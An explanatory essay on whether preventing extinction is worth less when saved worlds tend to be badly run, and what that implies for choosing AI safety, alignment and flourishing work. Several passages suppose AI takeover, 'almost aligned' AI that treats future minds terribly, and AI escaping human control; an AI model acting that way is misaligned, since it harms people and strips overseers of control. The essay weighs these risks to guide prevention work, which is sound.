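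Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar argument about the preferences of future people, which might match what we would want after careful reflection or be unrelated to it, but are very unlikely to be its exact opposite. Powerful people who act on such preferences will therefore probably do more good than harm on purpose. The harm comes mostly from side effects, when they are indifferent to the beings affected. In factory farming today, for example, farmers raise animals for food and the suffering is incidental.

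Trammell thought that only people who are very confident, or who think doom is very near, should rely on this optimism before anyone has done a full analysis. For those who do think doom is near, the commenter proposed a compromise in which most people would work on preventing catastrophes while a few thought about the philosophy.

The broad facts are better evidence that the future is good than that all futures are equally good. Agents pursue their own happiness in both well-run and badly run worlds, but a badly run world may still produce much less of it or die out sooner. These differences are what matter when comparing two prevention projects that both do good. The general argument is most useful against the more alarming possibility that saving some worlds does harm.

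### Saved worlds with bad futures

MacAskill and Trammell write in a footnote that, on some moral views, the expected value of a saved world could be negative even if the future as a whole is good. Worlds with a high risk of extinction may also be ones where people make terrible threats against each other or suffering is enormous in scale. A commenter on the 2018 post raised a related worry about AI that is "almost aligned". In the two-state example, if the badly run future is worth less than minus 1% of the best feasible future, a saved world has negative value on average, although the plain average is still close to 9%.

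A common response, the option value argument, is that later generations could correct the mistake. On this view, if we are unsure whether the future will be good, we should keep civilisation going, because people who know more can end it later, but nobody can reverse extinction.

An October 2023 post, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, argues that the argument fails in the worlds that would need correcting. The inhabitants of a dystopia would probably be unable or unwilling to stop and reflect together on whether their civilisation should continue. If they were able and willing, it is hard to see why their world would be so bad.

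The post draws on Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who considered whether later generations might decide not to settle space. To refrain for moral reasons, those generations would need good values, a good understanding of the consequences, enough unselfishness to give up the profits, and enough coordination to stop anyone from going alone. But people like that would probably settle space fairly decently. The worst futures probably involve indifferent or malicious agents, who would make a worse decision than we would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore estimate a moderate option value, about 0.07 on a scale where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between -0.9 and 0.9.

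Anthis calls the option value argument circular, since the people it tries to persuade already doubt that humanity will use its options well. He adds that an advanced civilisation may have no easy "off switch", especially once it has sent self-replicating probes into space. But Lukas Gloor, quoted in the 2023 post, thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, because even a careful and compassionate civilisation would still have some risks of suffering to reduce, and it might discover new considerations.

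The option value argument and the malleability objection both rely on later people being better than we are. The malleability objection weakens Trammell's argument if badly run worlds usually improve, but the option value argument has to hold in the worlds that don't improve, which may be overrepresented among those that rescues save.

None of this is a case for letting catastrophes happen. The 2023 post says explicitly that the lesson is to put some effort into improving the future if humanity survives, not to consider increasing extinction risk. Even for a pessimist, the value of preventing extinction depends on what would replace humanity. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such a replacement to be further from our considered values than our descendants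 would be. They also point out that work against extinction often promotes peace and international coordination, which would improve the worlds it saves. Overall, they judge such work to be between neutral and extremely good on most views that rank actions by their consequences.

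## What follows for choosing AI safety work

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. One of the most important unknowns for people who work on AI safety is how difficult this will be for systems much more capable than their makers. If it is easy, developers will probably manage without extra help, and if it is close to impossible, extra help will rarely be enough. Lukas Gloor, commenting on Trammell's post in 2022, suggested that alignment research matters most where the problem is "neither too hard nor too easy".

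### How hard alignment turns out to be

Suppose, for illustration, that alignment could be easy, moderately hard or very hard, and that extra research raises the chance of survival by four percentage points if it is moderately hard but barely changes it otherwise.

| | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of survival without extra research | 95% | 50% | 2% |
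| Points added by extra research | 0.2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Share of worlds that survive without it | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Share of worlds that perish without it | 4% | 32% | 63% |
| Share of saved worlds | 6% | 92% | 2% |

AI safety research makes a difference almost entirely in worlds where making AI safe is moderately difficult. People who plan by imagining how humanity survives will mostly picture worlds where it is easy, while those who imagine how humanity dies out will mostly picture worlds where it is hard.

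Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In a 2022 post, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the researcher John Wentworth argued that if this method works for alignment, humanity will probably survive, so people who want to improve its chances should mostly focus on worlds where it doesn't work. That is a good reason to set the easy worlds aside, but it doesn't tell us how difficult a world to plan for, because that depends on whether anything we do there would succeed.

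The 92% comes largely from the assumed four points. If a unit of research instead shifted the log-odds of survival equally in every world, only 75% of saved worlds would be middling, but the conclusion would be the same.

Not knowing the difficulty also lowers the return on effort. Forethought's essay on predetermined outcomes compares two city councils, each with even odds of passing a bill. In one, the members are undecided. In the other, they will follow a mayor who has already chosen a side, though you don't know which. Lobbying the members is much more promising in the first case. If *p* is the true chance of success and *m* is your average estimate of it, the expected effect of a small effort is proportional to

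*m*(1 − *m*) − variance of *p*

In the alignment example, the average chance of survival is about 54%. If every world had that chance, the same effort would raise the average chance of survival two and a half times as much as it does in the example, where the chances vary widely between worlds.

Gloor also noticed that the middling worlds contain people who would build misaligned AI if nobody gave them better methods. Alignment research is therefore worth more alongside work to spread a safety mindset and build leading coalitions of careful research teams. Suppose researchers have a 30% chance of finding a method that works, and developers have a 40% chance of adopting it if they do, so the chance of success is 12%. Raising the chance of finding a method to 40% would add four percentage points, and raising the chance of adoption to 60% would add six, but doing both would add twelve.

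### When advanced AI arrives

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies similar reasoning to worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The good done by preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that follows, and that value may depend on the date of automation. Many people would give priority to the earliest date because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and the risk of takeover will be higher, but those reasons concern only the reduction in risk.

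Forethought estimates that, if there is no takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55–90% more than in the 2045 one. An early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people end up controlling most of the world's resources, while a late one gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence over the outcome. On these estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

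Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well clear that bar. Donors probably don't, because new projects need time to absorb large sums and because a slower transition might let donors pay for many AI researchers that people can still control. For work that improves the future given no takeover, scenarios more than ten years away look best. All of this comes from what Forethought calls a rough research note.

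The calculation also omits Trammell's correction within each scenario. It uses the default value of the future without a takeover, which is the value of an average surviving world at that date. The correction probably differs between scenarios. With so little time to prepare, even a well-run world might need rescuing in 2027, but a world that still needs rescuing after another eight or eighteen years of warning looks worse. If the correction took a third off the value of the 2035 scenario and nothing off the 2027 one, the advantage of 2035 would disappear.

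### Which risks and which methods

One commenter on the 2018 post made a quick guess that careful analysis would put more emphasis on AI and less on nuclear war. The guess has some merit, because a nuclear war that somebody had to prevent suggests violent or careless governments, whereas an AI takeover might threaten a decent and competent civilisation simply because alignment is hard.

But the danger from AI may come from recklessness as well as technical difficulty. If the main problem is companies or governments racing ahead despite clear warnings, the worlds that AI safety work saves are badly run in much the same way as the worlds that nuclear diplomacy saves. Gloor's middling worlds involve both, since the technical problem is hard enough to need extra work and some developers would go ahead without it.

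The same commenter expected less emphasis on methods that risk producing "almost aligned" AI. An AI indifferent to everything people value might leave a future worth nothing, but one that has learned most human values, with something important missing or reversed, might fill the future with minds and treat them terribly. The commenter compared the adjustment to a much milder version of what negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, recommend.

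Suppose a cautious method raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, and the worlds it saves have futures worth 10% as much as the best feasible future. A riskier method raises the chance by two points, but only three quarters of the worlds it saves have futures that good, and the rest have futures worth minus 20%. In expectation, the cautious method gains 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future and the riskier one gains 0.05%. The cautious method is therefore better, even though someone who counted only survival would choose the riskier one.

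So far the alternative to a saved world has been a future worth zero. In a December 2021 comment, TianyiQ asked which world each kind of prevention "precludes", and gave four examples:

- If the Earth blew apart, it would leave no life here at all.
- If a pandemic killed everyone, another intelligent species might evolve to take humanity's place.
- If unaligned AI took over, it might go on to conquer the wider universe.
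- If humanity survived but fell far short of its potential, the disappointing future would itself be the thing to prevent.

TianyiQ was highly unsure how to rank these but guessed that the disappointing human future was the worst, followed by the pandemic, the AI takeover and finally the destroyed Earth.

MacAskill and Trammell deal with part of this in Forethought's supplement. They think the odds are about even that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. If aliens would have used those resources well, an AI that takes over and spreads worthless structures through space does harm by getting there first. On a strict reading of their definitions, such a takeover would count as "survival" with a very negative value. They avoid this by setting the zero point at a takeover by AI that has no feelings and no worthwhile goals.

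To compare different risks, though, we have to subtract the value of the world after the catastrophe from the value of the saved world. Trammell's correction makes that subtraction more important. Suppose the world after a pandemic is worth 1%, because something else may evolve, and the world after an AI takeover is worth minus 1%. If saved worlds are worth 10%, preventing the pandemic gains 9% and preventing the takeover gains 11%, a small difference. If saved worlds are worth only 1.9%, as in the two-state example, the gains are 0.9% and 2.9%, so preventing the takeover is more than three times as valuable.

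### Survival or flourishing

If saved worlds tend to have poor futures, it may be better to improve the worlds that would survive anyway. MacAskill and Trammell argue that Trammell's correction lowers the value of raising S, the chance of surviving this century, but barely changes the value of raising F, the quality of the future given survival.

They already considered flourishing (F) a larger problem than survival (S). With S at 80% and F at 10%, survival is 20 points below its ceiling and flourishing is 90 points below. Closing 1% of the survival gap raises S by 0.2 points, which is worth 0.02% of a best feasible future. Closing 1% of the flourishing gap raises F by 0.9 points, which is worth 0.72%, or 36 times as much. If F is 1.9% in the worlds that extra survival work saves, as in the two-state example, rather than 10%, the ratio rises to about 190. Without this correction, the ratio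 ranges from 1.9 to 9,801 across the values of S and F that they consider reasonable, and they settle on something like 100.

MacAskill and Trammell also expect F to remain more neglected than survival, because most people badly want to stay alive. Based on the values the US government uses for reducing risks of death, Americans would pay more than a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. There is no comparable demand for, say, using distant star systems well. They guess that F is 10 to 100 times more neglected.

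The weakest part of their case is tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of effort produces. They say that if the case fails, it "probably fails here". A single company or foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment, but rights for AI systems or rules for settling space need regulation, often international. Some of these questions will arise only after AI has begun to accelerate its own development, when today's work may be irrelevant. Building a new field also takes years, and superintelligence might arrive sooner. They estimate that work on F is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on S, which roughly cancels F's advantage in neglectedness and leaves the difference in scale. Although this arithmetic would support a stronger claim, they conclude only that F is at least comparable to S in priority.

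MacAskill and Trammell are optimistic mainly because AI safety once looked just as hopeless. A decade ago there was almost nowhere to work on it or donate, and they were sceptical themselves. Researchers made progress by studying early versions of the problem in the systems they had. MacAskill and Trammell suggest doing the same with F, for instance by working out what values to give current AI systems, or by settling who owns what in asteroid mining before anyone divides up the stars. Ideally, the chosen values would produce a good future even if the AI escaped human control, so the work would improve the future whether or not AI safety succeeded.

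The argument about predetermined outcomes, by contrast, favors survival work. Flourishing might be nearly guaranteed or nearly impossible whatever we do, and people know less about it than about survival. On the best guesses in Forethought's essay, allowing for that uncertainty cuts the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60% and makes survival work look about twice as good by comparison. The essay treats a factor of two as small given so much uncertainty.

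Some people prefer work on flourishing for a simpler reason. In a discussion below MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), one commenter argued that promoting flourishing is more robustly good than ensuring survival, which may turn out badly if, for example, people create digital minds that suffer. Another replied that concrete projects to promote flourishing are rarely so robust, whereas keeping humanity alive often looks like one of the most robust things anyone can do. Giving digital minds rights, for instance, might protect them but could also disempower humans, who would be vastly outnumbered. MacAskill accepted both points and added Trammell's argument as a further reason to doubt that survival work is robustly good.

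The disagreement is partly about what "flourishing" covers. A project that aims at a good future can still go wrong, even though a good future is good by definition. The fair comparison is between particular projects, and there it is much less obvious that F is robust.

### If survival is unlikely

MacAskill warns that the case for F "doesn't go through" for anyone who thinks doom is very likely. The formula behind the factor of 36 gives a rough threshold. Closing 1% of the gap in flourishing is worth more than closing 1% of the gap in survival whenever S is larger than F. If F is 10% and the chance of survival is 50%, flourishing is still the bigger problem by a factor of nine. Survival becomes the bigger problem only when its chance falls below 10%.

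Estimates of the risk vary widely. MacAskill cites a superforecaster survey that put the chance of extinction this century at 1%, the forecasting site Metaculus, which put it at about 4%, and Toby Ord, who put the chance of any existential catastrophe at 16%. At the high end, Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

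Pessimism also weakens Trammell's own correction. Suppose the risk is 90% in the well-run state and 98% in the badly-run one, with F still at 19% and 1%, and an intervention stops the same share of catastrophes in both. About 52% of saved worlds are then badly run, barely more than the original half, and a saved world is worth 9.6% on average. A pessimist learns little from hearing that catastrophe was on its way, because it nearly always was. Hearing that the world survived is much more informative, since well-run worlds make up 83% of the survivors and an average surviving world is worth 16%.

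A LessWrong writer thought this situation made work on F less attractive, although it sounds encouraging for such work. If survival is unlikely, something unusual probably happened in the worlds that survived. Perhaps a group used AI to stage a coup, or terrorists destroyed enough data centres to halt development. These worlds are hard to reason about because familiar trends no longer hold in them.

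The futures in which humanity survives also differ greatly from one another. Humanity might survive because governments were unexpectedly wise and acted on early warnings, or because they were unexpectedly foolish and fought a nuclear war that stopped AI development. Shifting power from AI companies to governments would probably improve the first future but harm the second. Any upheaval that allowed the world to survive may also wipe out the effects of earlier work, for example by destroying the state that passed a useful law.

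Conditioning on survival can even change a person's moral beliefs. In Trammell's example, someone is unsure whether animals matter as much as humans and whether people can build machines as intelligent as humans. Both are less likely if humans are special in some deep way. Survival is more likely if such machines are impossible, so assuming survival makes it more likely that humans are special. The person's credence that animals matter equally therefore drops from 59% to 34%.

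The effect is real, but only if one accepts the link between the two questions. Someone who thinks the moral standing of animals is unrelated to whether engineers can build intelligent machines has no reason to change their mind. The writer also allows that survival could be improbable without the surviving world being strange. If survival depended on a lucky set of random starting numbers in one AI training run, the surviving worlds would look ordinary in every other way. A pessimist who thinks survival would take that kind of luck can still plan for a recognisable future.

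### Whether the estimates can guide anyone

Gloor thought he might draw few useful conclusions from this reasoning because the effects of new technology are hard to predict. He also suggested that the argument may undermine itself, because it matters most to people who start out very uncertain, and they are badly placed to have much impact.

We need the correction only because we don't know which state the world is in, and the variance formula shows that this uncertainty often makes effort less effective. But anyone choosing between two projects has to choose under that uncertainty. The argument can still favour one of them, even if a better-informed person could achieve more than either project would.

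The commenter who favoured AI over nuclear risk doubted that more than a few days of study would be worthwhile. Anyone doing such a study would soon have to ask whether a society recovering from a near-extinction plague would be better or worse placed to build a great future, or what a world looks like after narrowly avoiding an AI catastrophe. People have since spent much longer than a few days on such questions. Forethought's work on timelines does lead to different advice for donors and researchers, but it depends on an estimated difference of 30–50%, which a modest change in the assumptions could erase.

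Anthony DiGiovanni raises a more radical objection in a 2025 series on "unawareness". He argues that we can't describe possible futures in enough detail to give our actions a precise expected value, and that some important possibilities haven't occurred to us at all. Any estimate of that value should therefore be a range. If the ranges for two actions are wide enough, neither action is better. They aren't equally good either, since a small improvement to one wouldn't make it better than the other, as it would if they were tied.

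DiGiovanni accepts that ranges can support some rankings. We know that the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing the height of either. In the calculations based on the two-state example, a saved world was worth between 1.9% and 14% of a best feasible future, depending only on where the intervention worked. Raising S by one point would therefore gain between 0.019% and 0.14%. Raising F by one point gains 0.8%, which is clearly more. But if the same money buys only a tenth to a hundredth as many points of F, the gain is between 0.008% and 0.08%, and the ranges overlap. These calculations also assume that we have the right list of states, which DiGiovanni doubts.

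His evidence includes cases where a new consideration reversed the apparent value of an action. Early warnings about dangerous AI seemed clearly good, but they may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it. Trammell's argument is similar. People who had thought about existential risk for years had not considered it, and in its extreme form it implies that preventing a catastrophe can do harm. There are probably more such considerations that no one has noticed yet.

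The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* collected replies to DiGiovanni in August 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, counted 76 essays in the accompanying competition, which DiGiovanni helped to judge. One of them, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, points out that there is no clear line between problems we understand well enough to trust our best guess and problems so obscure that we should suspend judgement. DiGiovanni recognises some version of this difficulty but holds that the good of the whole universe falls on the obscure side. The essay objects to the most sweeping version of that claim. The lack of a clear line does make it hard to declare every long-term judgement worthless, but it doesn't help us decide which ones to trust.

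Another entry argues that we may ignore unawareness on practical grounds, because no starting set of probabilities is uniquely correct and we can choose one that makes decisions possible. The set it chooses gives little weight to arguments that rely on a small chance of an enormous effect and are very sensitive to unknown quantities. This works well for malaria charities, whose main effects are measurable. It is less helpful here, because a donation that slightly lowers the chance of an AI takeover also has a small chance of an enormous effect. A rule strict enough to dismiss Trammell's correction might dismiss Bostrom's original calculation too.

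Researchers may be able to judge where effort changes the outcome more reliably than they can judge the value of the far future. They can learn something about how hard alignment is by testing methods on current systems, and they can see whether developers adopt the methods that work, but they can't observe how well a saved world turns out over a million years. DiGiovanni would still object that the next five to ten years may be nearly as hard to predict, since rapid AI development could bring a century of change in that time.
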